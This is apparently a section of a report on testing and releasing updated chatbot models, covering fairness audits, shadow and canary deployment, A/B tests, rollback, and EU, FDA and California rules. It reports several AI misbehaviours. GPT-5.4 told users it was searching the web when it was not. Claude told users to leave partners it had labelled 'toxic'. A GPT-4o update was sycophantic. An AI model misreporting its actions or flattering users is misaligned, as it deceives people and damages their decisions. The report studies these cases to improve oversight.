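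A developer can turn each important quality into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response is correct, leaves out a necessary warning or talks down to the user. The old and new models then answer the same prompts, and the developer calculates each group's rate as in the paired audit. Suppose a chatbot for tenants correctly answers 84% of questions written in fluent English and 76% of the same questions written as non-native speakers would write them. If an update raises these rates to 88% and 77%, both groups benefit, but the gap grows from 8 to 11 percentage points.

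OpenAI uses a version of this approach for gender. Its April 2026 test of GPT-5.5 used more than 600 prompts in which the user gave a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then made a request such as "Write a fairytale." Another model, GPT-4o, rated whether the answers differed in a way that reflected harmful stereotypes. GPT-5.5 did about as well as earlier versions.

The prompts are difficult, so OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. It chose prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often showed bias, so the test could miss stereotypes that only newer models have. This risk is real. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) found that bias in invented characters did not decline steadily over five generations of OpenAI's models and often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

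Changing only the name shows whether the model treats people differently because of who they seem to be. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) uses names in this way to test answers to library users. But this method cannot detect poor service that arises from how people write or what they ask about. To detect that, a developer also needs real or realistic questions of similar difficulty from each group. Standard bias tests do not measure differences in how well a model serves the people asking the questions. For example, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic included in its June 2026 release tests, checks for stereotypes about the people described in a question.

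Repeated requests that use the same few names are not independent evidence, and neither are rewordings of one question. Facchini sent each model 5,400 requests per start-up pitch in each round, but the requests used only 36 names. The fall in GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities looked statistically significant with every request counted as independent, but not with the names treated as the sample. In a chatbot audit, a bootstrap should therefore resample whole prompts, each with all its variants and repeated answers. To generalise to other names, the developer also needs to test many names.

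The grader's accuracy also needs to be checked in each group. If an AI grader wrongly rejects 5% of good English answers and 12% of good Spanish answers, two equally good sets of answers would appear to have a gap of up to seven points. To find out whether the grader or the chatbot is responsible, people fluent in each language can grade a random sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version wrote each one.

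## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A new version that passes every test can still fail in use, because people bring problems that no test suite includes. Developers therefore often release it in stages, giving it to more people only if it has done well with fewer. This table gives one possible plan for a chatbot with millions of users.

| Stage | Who sees the answers | What it can reveal | How long | What should stop it |
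|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen run | Reviewers only | Fairly common misbehaviour in realistic conversations | Until the sample is large enough | A serious new behaviour, or a rate above the release margin |
| Volunteers | Staff and users who opt in | Odd tone, broken features, trouble in long conversations | One to two weeks | One confirmed serious harm, or the same concern from several testers |
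| Small share of traffic | 1% to 10% of users | Crashes and sudden jumps in errors or complaints | One to two days | Any clear worsening compared with the current model |
| A/B test | Up to half of users | Small average differences | At least a week | A safety loss beyond the margin, however good the ratings |
| Full release | Nearly everyone | Rare and slow harms | A month or more of close monitoring | The rollback triggers |

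### Running the candidate unseen

In a shadow deployment, software sends live requests to both the current model and the candidate but shows users only the current model's answers, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests this for high-risk uses, because staff can check the candidate's output before anyone acts on it. In a chat, however, users reply to the current model's answers, so a shadow deployment doesn't test the candidate in a conversation based on its own answers.

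*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that replays recorded conversations. OpenAI removes the last answer from a recent conversation, has the candidate model write a new one and uses AI graders to search the results for misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders score real conversations so that OpenAI can check its forecasts of the model's behaviour.

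*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports some success with the method, based on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. In 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, compared with 7 for prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble in the past. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that nothing would change. Its predictions were closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though they were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. The simulation is therefore most useful as a warning of large changes.

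Simulating a release can also miss problems. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but told the user it was searching. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real tools. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The candidate model writes only one answer per conversation, so the simulation may not show harm that the model would cause gradually over many turns.

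Models seldom classify simulated conversations as tests, which is an advantage over a test suite. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of simulated conversations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the prompts in some standard benchmarks. A developer without enough logs can start from public ones. OpenAI's forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, compared with 1.75 when based on its own recent data.

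### Volunteers and the first share of traffic

Volunteers can use the candidate for their own work over many days, which no replay allows. But they tend to be enthusiasts and know they are testing something, so their approval is weak evidence of how a vulnerable or inexperienced user will fare. Staff testers also need to use the version that customers will get. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to have more of its employees use the exact public build of Claude Code, after internal use had failed to reproduce customers' problems.

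The next step is a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. For changes to a prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back immediately if quality or satisfaction drops. That is long enough to expose a fault that breaks many answers, but too short to reveal a retrained model's subtler effects.

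The comparison group must use the current model while the test group uses the new one. If a homework chatbot is updated in exam week, comparing that week with the previous one would mix the effect of the new model with the effect of harder questions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) also points out that the change in users or data that prompted the retraining may have corrupted the new version. For example, a model retrained after a wave of hostile ratings may have learned from them.

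### The A/B test

The canary stage limits damage, while the A/B test measures differences precisely. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how staff at LinkedIn confused these purposes. They often left a test at 5% of users for days, waiting for a statistically significant result. If a share *q* of users gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to

1 / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

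The margin of error is smallest when *q*, the share of users who get the new version, is 50%. At 5%, it is about 2.3 times as wide. LinkedIn therefore advised its teams to move to 50% as soon as the risk looked small. It also advised them to stay there for at least a week, because a one-day test mostly measures heavy users and some reactions to a new feature fade with the novelty.

A small test can do more damage than a large one if it runs longer. Exposing 10% of users for 14 days is equivalent to exposing all users for 1.4 days, while exposing 50% for two days is equivalent to exposing all users for one day. In LinkedIn's example of a 1% loss of revenue, only the larger test would detect the loss.

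This argument does not apply to harms that take time to appear, for which a longer test on a small share of users is safer. If dependence on a chatbot takes 30 days to show, enlarging the test from 5% to 50% of users exposes ten times as many people without revealing the problem any sooner.

A week-long test is also too slow for a five-hour retraining cycle, because the developer would release 33 more versions before the test ended. The developer could instead keep one group of users on a fixed version for the week while another group receives every update. Comparing the groups would show whether the updates had helped overall, but not which ones had.

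### What A/B tests miss

A/B tests usually measure ratings and return visits, so a candidate can win through behaviour that users like but that harms them. Other harms fall on people outside the test, who can't rate the responses. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them.

It is less clear whether short tests also mislead about slow effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, which run most experiments for two weeks or less. Most participants thought effects seldom change direction later. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

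The exceptions often involved the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. They were more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group. A three-week test would have favoured the worse content both times. Flattery may work like clickbait, though the workshop's evidence came from feeds, search engines and shops, not chatbots.

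Longer tests alone would not solve the problem. The platforms wanted to predict business results such as daily use, and a person who has become dependent on a chatbot counts as a success by that measure, however long the test lasts.

### A harm that affects one user in 1,000

Suppose a developer runs an A/B test on 10,000 users and gives half of them the candidate model. If the candidate seriously harms one user in 1,000 and the current model harms none, the candidate will seriously harm about five of its 5,000 users.

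Suppose that half of all users normally return the following week, and that all five would have done so but now leave. The return rate falls from 50% to 49.9%. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.25 / 5,000 + 0.25 / 5,000) = 1 percentage point,

which is ten times the size of the effect. Detecting the drop reliably would take about 3.1 million users per group. If the five people like what the chatbot tells them, the averages may improve instead. After a full release to ten million users, about 10,000 would suffer the harm.

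Looking for the harm directly works much better. If reviewers could identify every case, they would find about five in the candidate's group and none in the other. If the two models were equally harmful, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance of all five cases falling in the candidate's group, so even this small test would give a useful warning.

Reviewers cannot read every user's history, and a random sample of 500 of the candidate's users would have only a 39% chance of including anyone affected. If an automated classifier caught 80% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other users, it would flag about 54 people in the candidate's group, four of them correctly, and about 50 in the other group. A small team could read these roughly 100 histories in a few days.

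### Measures that do not depend on approval

Reviews of model answers need two samples, a random one to get an unbiased estimate of how common a problem is and a flagged one to find rare cases. Reviewers should not know which model wrote an answer, and they should work from specific questions, such as whether the chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help or condemned a person after hearing only one side. For a coding assistant, the developer can scan accepted code for security holes, which also protects customers who use the resulting software but never use the assistant.

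Delayed surveys can detect harms that appear after the conversation. Two to four weeks after it, the developer asks randomly chosen users from both groups whether they followed the advice and how it turned out. Detecting a rise in regretted decisions from 10% to 15% takes about 540 answers per group. If one person in ten replies, the developer needs to invite about 5,400 people per group, including those who have stopped using the product.

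Surveys should ask users about events, such as whether they have stopped a treatment or lost touch with friends, as well as about regret, because users who still hold a false belief may not regret the conversation that led to it. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of these users expressed continued belief. Users in the worst condition may not reply, so surveys cannot replace reviewing conversations.

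### Monitoring after release

After a full release, the developer can keep a few per cent of users on the old version for a month or more. LinkedIn found that most such holdouts ended without anyone learning anything, so the developer should write down beforehand what it wants to learn. It should still give these users any fix for a known serious harm.

Sampling conversations raises a privacy problem. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically and reported only totals. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that lets researchers study summaries of groups of similar conversations. The summaries did not always match the conversations, which made the results somewhat less accurate. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person who got worse over several weeks.

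Developers can use forecasts made before release to set alarm levels, if they allow for forecast error. OpenAI's forecasts were wrong by a median factor of 1.5. If a developer tracked 20 behaviours with that accuracy, about ten would be more than 1.5 times above or below the forecast even if nothing unexpected had happened. For most behaviours, an alarm at three times the forecast would be more practical than one at 1.5 times, with a lower limit for the most dangerous behaviours.

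Alerts also need to run separately for each group of users. If Portuguese speakers make up 3% of users and their complaint rate rises from 2% to 6% while everyone else's stays at 2%, the overall rate rises only to 2.12%. Technical groups, such as people whose requests go through a particular cloud provider, need separate alerts too.

### Giving people a way to complain

Sampling will miss some harms that users could report. In a study of feedback tools with eBay, Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI and found that eight had no way to give feedback on the AI. They then built a prototype and asked 13 eBay users to report imagined problems with it.

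Participants in Frik and colleagues' study readily used thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer, but when the problem seemed serious, some ignored the thumbs and looked for a report link or customer support. A developer who counts only thumbs-downs could therefore miss the most serious complaints. The researchers recommend placing thumbs below each answer, followed by an optional list of common problems and a text box, with a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu.

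The list should mention harm and bias, since users may not otherwise realise the company wants to hear about them. "Unsafe" made participants think mainly of physical danger, so the researchers suggest "Inappropriate or harmful" instead. They also found that few products invited feedback on a whole chat, which is where a user would report a chatbot that had become steadily more flattering.

These recommendations are sensible, but the study was small. Its participants, aged 36 to 70, dealt with invented problems on a shopping site, and nobody measured whether the new form led to more reports of real harm.

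### Faults that look like a worse model

Good monitoring can show that answers have become worse without showing why. Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when Claude's answers seemed to get worse for reasons other than its weights.

| Fault | Period | Why it was hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August to 4 September 2025, longer on some platforms | It affected few requests at first |
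| Servers produced stray characters, such as Thai in English answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | It affected only some models and one platform |
| A compiler error sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | It came and went with unrelated settings, including debugging tools |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Internal tests showed only a slight loss |
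| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | It began only after a session had been idle for an hour |
| An instruction shortened answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | The first set of tests showed no loss |

In 2025 the faults overlapped, so users reported different symptoms at different rates. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, the routing error peaked at 0.18% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with an overall peak of 16%.

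Anthropic already tested changes on small canary groups, but its evaluations were too noisy to pick up the decline. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day the traffic change made the routing fault worse, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live system.

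Anthropic still took weeks to explain Claude's 2026 decline, which came from the product around the model and not from the servers. Two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from staff, who took more than a week to find its cause. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had meanwhile cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's responses to their complaints. Anthropic has since promised that any change that might make Claude less capable will go through broader tests, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which it runs for a while before wider release.

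Outsiders usually learn much less. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, reported a possible problem with that model but initially gave no cause.

Developers can shorten such searches by recording the model version, system prompt, settings and server behind every answer, and by keeping one dated list of all changes. Keeping a holdout group on the old model also helps. If answers get worse only for people with the new model, the update is the likely cause. If they get worse for the holdout group too, the developer should first check the servers, the surrounding software and what users are asking. Restoring the old weights would not have fixed any of the six faults in the table.

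### Preparing a rollback

A rollback works only if the old version still runs. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* argues that developers should restore the whole configuration, because a model may depend on a particular search index or way of preparing data. For example, an update to a support chatbot may include a new index of the company's documents. If the developer restores only the old model, the chatbot may retrieve the wrong pages. Serving a holdout group with the old version also keeps the complete old system in working order.

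The team should choose its triggers before the release, when nobody has a stake in defending the launch. One trigger might be that the rate of dangerous advice doubles in two daily samples in a row. Another might be that complaints triple in any large group while the holdout's rate stays flat. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* treats the length of the comparison and the size of the margin as settings to test by experiment. A developer can run the triggers on records from uneventful weeks to count false alarms, then plant faults to see how long detection takes. The staff member on duty should be able to act on a trigger without waiting for a meeting.

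Users keep using a bad model while the developer detects the problem, decides to roll back, and restores the old version. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours, but it began three days after the update had reached everyone. Changing the system prompt can reduce harm until the rollback is complete. Restoring the old version in steps prevents a sudden load from causing new failures.

The previous version may have faults of its own, as OpenAI's did, or lack a recent safety fix. A developer that keeps several old versions, each with its test results, can choose which one to restore. If all of them are worse than the new model on some serious harm, quickly correcting the new model may be safer than rolling back.

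Rapid retraining also complicates rollback. If a developer updates every five hours and discovers a fault three days after it entered the model, 14 later versions may have inherited it, so going back one version would not remove it. The faulty model's conversations may also be in the training data, and the product may have saved false "memories" about users from them. The developer therefore needs to label data by model version, remove or recheck what the faulty versions produced, and test any candidate version already in training.

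Users may also grow attached to a model, as many did to GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues describe users who treated Claude as a romantic partner, with anniversaries and "memory files" to preserve its identity between sessions, and who were distressed at the thought of losing it. This is a strong reason to act within days of a bad release. After several months, a developer may need to announce the change, explain it and support users who depend on the model. If the old model is dangerous, the developer can limit the riskiest conversations immediately and replace the model more gradually in the rest of the service.

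## What laws and company policies require when a model changes

Developers choose most of their own release checks, but some laws and published company policies require a new assessment when a model changes. None of the main laws or policies requires a full assessment after every update. They differ in what counts as a significant change, who decides, and which harms they cover.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

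The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies many of its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or forms part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on sale or in use that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Recital 128, an explanatory passage published with the Act, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. It exempts changes that result from a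 system's continued learning if the provider determined those changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and wants to retrain it every month on recruiters' decisions. The original assessment could describe the data, the training method and the limits each version must meet, such as a maximum gap in error rates between men and women. Monthly updates within those limits could then go ahead without a new assessment. If the company later wanted the software to score video interviews as well, it would probably need one.

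The recital describes systems that adapt automatically, but in most retraining cycles engineers train and release each version. The same approach should work for these releases too, because the definition in Article 3 excludes any change planned in the original assessment.

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. In the hiring example, recruiters mostly interview people the software ranked highly, so their decisions provide little information about the people it ranked low. The provider could ask recruiters to also review some low-ranked applicants. The Act does not prescribe a method or specify how much remaining bias is acceptable.

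After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check that it still complies. Ceross and Zhu note that this monitoring includes risks to fundamental rights. A provider that says an update reduced discrimination therefore needs sound statistical evidence, because a false claim could discourage further investigation.

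The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates; Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) marks up the proposed amendments line by line. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Providers should check the current consolidated Act for the date that applies to their type of system, because the provisional agreement has no legal force until the amendment takes effect.

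### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU AI Act does not usually class a general chatbot as a high-risk system. It regulates the model behind the chatbot under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies have struggled to tell when changing someone else's model makes them legally responsible for the result. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, by a group of companies that adopted the rules early, calls the Act's definition of substantial modification vague.

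As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 10²⁵. Retraining on user feedback would rarely come close to this limit. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model.

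The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Guo and colleagues broke a model's refusals by training it on 100 harmless examples, which takes almost no computing power. The EU's Joint Research Centre has examined a more direct approach: comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. It suggests that these comparisons could form part of a broader assessment of whether a modified model counts as a new one. One way to compare individual answers is to count negative flips, which are answers that were right before an update and wrong after it.

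Developers of the most powerful models can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a report for each model explaining why the model's systemic risks (large-scale risks to the public) are acceptable. The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines that explanation, such as further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the changed model.

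The code also requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is based mainly on this chapter and has a section on report updates.

The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes closest to sycophancy, but the code defines it as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. Flattery that a chatbot learned because users rated it highly may not meet that definition. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental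 rights. A developer could treat widespread sycophancy or discrimination as one of these, but the code leaves much of that judgement to the developer.

### Planned updates to medical devices

In the United States, a company that makes medical AI can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future updates along with the device. It submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025):

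- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without submitting each one for review. Other significant changes may need a new application, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when they do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

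The FDA illustrated the approach with an example of intensive care software in a 2019 discussion paper that preceded the guidance. The software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to produce fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many real emergencies. The plan describes how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, compare the versions and analyse the results.

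In the first scenario, the retrained software gives fewer false alarms and is just as sensitive. The manufacturer has followed its plan, so it can release the update without another review. In the second, the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins and wants to advertise this. The plan did not cover that claim, so the FDA would need to review it, even though the manufacturer used the agreed methods to retrain and test the software.

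A plan of this kind works as a release gate, so it should set a margin for missed emergencies and require enough test cases to show that a candidate stays within that margin. It should also require each version to be compared with the one the FDA originally authorised, to prevent the gradual losses that Feng and colleagues simulated.

The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the agency's usual statement that guidance documents do not create legally enforceable duties. But the law on medical devices is binding, and a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be selling a device illegally.

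This is the clearest system for approving updates in advance, but little evidence shows how well it works for rapid retraining. Wu and colleagues found reports of retraining on new data for very few authorised AI devices. Developers must also know what they want to change before they can write a plan, which is easier for an alarm than for a chatbot that people use for many purposes.

### California's rules on modified models

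California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and sets extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. The larger companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

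The law does not define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in a published safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report. One company could set the threshold at a certain rise in test scores and another at a certain amount of extra training. The law requires companies to follow their frameworks and bans materially false statements about compliance, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

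Small updates count towards the computing threshold because the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations starts just below the threshold. If each update adds 10²³ operations, the 51st takes the model over it, in less than 11 days if there is an update every five hours. A developer near the threshold therefore needs to keep a running total of operations.

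The larger gap is in the kinds of harm the law covers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime autonomously, or escaping human control. Thousands of separate harmful conversations would not qualify, and neither would a widening gap in the quality of answers that English and Spanish speakers receive.

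A separate California law on training data covers many more products. Developers must publish documentation about the data before they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. The law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A company that retrains a chatbot on its users' conversations may therefore need to update its documentation, but the law does not require it to test the retrained chatbot.

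New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists choices California still has to make in applying its law, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be. More detailed frameworks could make it easier to check whether a company's definition of a substantial change is reasonable.

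### What the companies' own policies cover

The leading companies have published policies on when they assess new models for severe risks. The table describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as rewritten in February 2026, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | What leads to a new assessment or report | Main risks covered |
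|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use an existing one, or a small update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, and further analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report | Catastrophic risks, including weapons and misaligned AI |
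| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research by AI, loss of control |

Anthropic's regular reports make it harder for many small changes to go unexamined for long. Version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, includes rules for external review of these reports. OpenAI's policy explicitly covers small updates, but only when they make a model unexpectedly more capable.

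All three policies are designed mainly to catch models that have become more capable, whereas the harms in a feedback cycle often come from models that have become less honest, less cautious or less fair. An update can make a chatbot more sycophantic without improving its scores on biology or hacking tests, and such an update would not normally lead to a new assessment. Google DeepMind's category of harmful manipulation could cover extreme cases, but it concerns severe, large-scale harm.

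OpenAI and Anthropic run some tests for sycophancy or bias outside these policies, and OpenAI promised in 2025 to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour. But a company can drop a test from its usual practice more easily than it can abandon a published framework that California law requires it to follow.

Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version changed the policy substantially, and Anthropic describes it as voluntary. The company has also argued for a national rule requiring developers to update their published test reports, known as system cards, whenever they substantially modify a model.

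### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Companies can set release gates for themselves. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These programs detect attempts to use a model for harm, such as a cyberattack. Amodei wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

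The essay describes two other delays that are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable AI (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Johnson's article applies the six-week figure to a model's release, but Amodei gave it for the training delay. The release pause has no set end date and will last until a condition is met.

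The pause shows that a company can hold back a finished product because its safeguards are too weak, even when rivals are releasing models quickly. The condition also suits the risk, because better classifiers directly reduce the chance of misuse. But Anthropic has not said what score the classifiers must reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has met its own standard. The outside evaluators now working inside the company, including METR staff, may be able to judge.

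The pause covers new frontier models and leaves existing ones on sale. It was not designed for routine updates to those models, or for harms such as sycophancy that a misuse classifier would not detect. Amodei's legislative proposals have a similar focus. One would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had kept pace.

### Whether small updates can escape the rules

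OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, before most of these rules applied. Even if all of them had been in force, they probably would not have required a new official assessment. ChatGPT is not a high-risk system in ordinary use or an authorised medical device. The update did not pose a catastrophic risk as California defines it, or greatly increase the model's capabilities. The strongest case for a new assessment would have been under the EU code, if OpenAI had concluded that the change in the model's tendencies undermined its earlier risk assessment. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time, so it might not have noticed the change.

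Small updates can also add up to a large change. How well a rule deals with this depends on what it requires the developer to compare each new version with.

| Rule | Point of comparison | How small changes could escape |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | The original conformity assessment | The provider fails to notice that the system no longer complies |
| EU code of practice | The latest model report | Harm builds up between reports, or falls outside the risks covered |
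| FDA change plan | The limits in the authorised plan | The plan compares each version only with the last |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own definition | The definition counts only large changes made at once |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems are the strongest as written, because a provider that splits a change into 100 parts is still responsible if the final system fails the requirements. In practice, the provider usually has to discover the failure through its own monitoring. California's law is the easiest to avoid by making changes in small steps, although a company that did this deliberately would risk misleading the public about its framework.

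Small, frequent updates can escape rules written for large ones, especially for ordinary chatbots. But requiring an assessment after "any modification" instead of a "substantial modification" would not have caught the GPT-4o problem unless the assessment also covered sycophancy. For that kind of harm, the choice of which risks to assess matters more than the size of the update.

### The cost of reassessing every update

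Reassessing every update would delay all of them, including safety fixes. If someone finds a phrase that makes a chatbot give instructions for making a poison, users are safer with a quick repair than with a two-month review. Reassessment would also heavily burden developers that retrain often. A developer that retrains every five hours produces 1,752 versions a year. If a full assessment took ten days and the developer could do only one at a time, it could assess about 36 of them, and most of those would be out of date before their assessments ended.

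A strict rule could make a product less safe. A developer might respond to it by releasing fewer, larger updates, which could introduce more faults at once. It might also adjust the system prompt instead of changing the weights, even when retraining would fix the problem better.

Approving a type of update in advance avoids much of this delay. A chatbot developer could borrow the idea from the FDA without a regulator's permission. The developer's plan could let routine updates go ahead if they pass the blocking tests and stay within fixed limits of a frozen baseline. The plan could also require a full assessment after a set period, after a set amount of total change in behaviour, or whenever the product gains a new purpose or begins to learn from a new user signal.

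Urgent fixes need a shorter release process. The developer could release a fix after a small set of automated tests, including one for unnecessary refusals, and complete the remaining tests within a few days while staying ready to roll the fix back. It should define "urgent" in advance and record who approved each use of the shorter process, or staff may start using it for ordinary updates that are running late.
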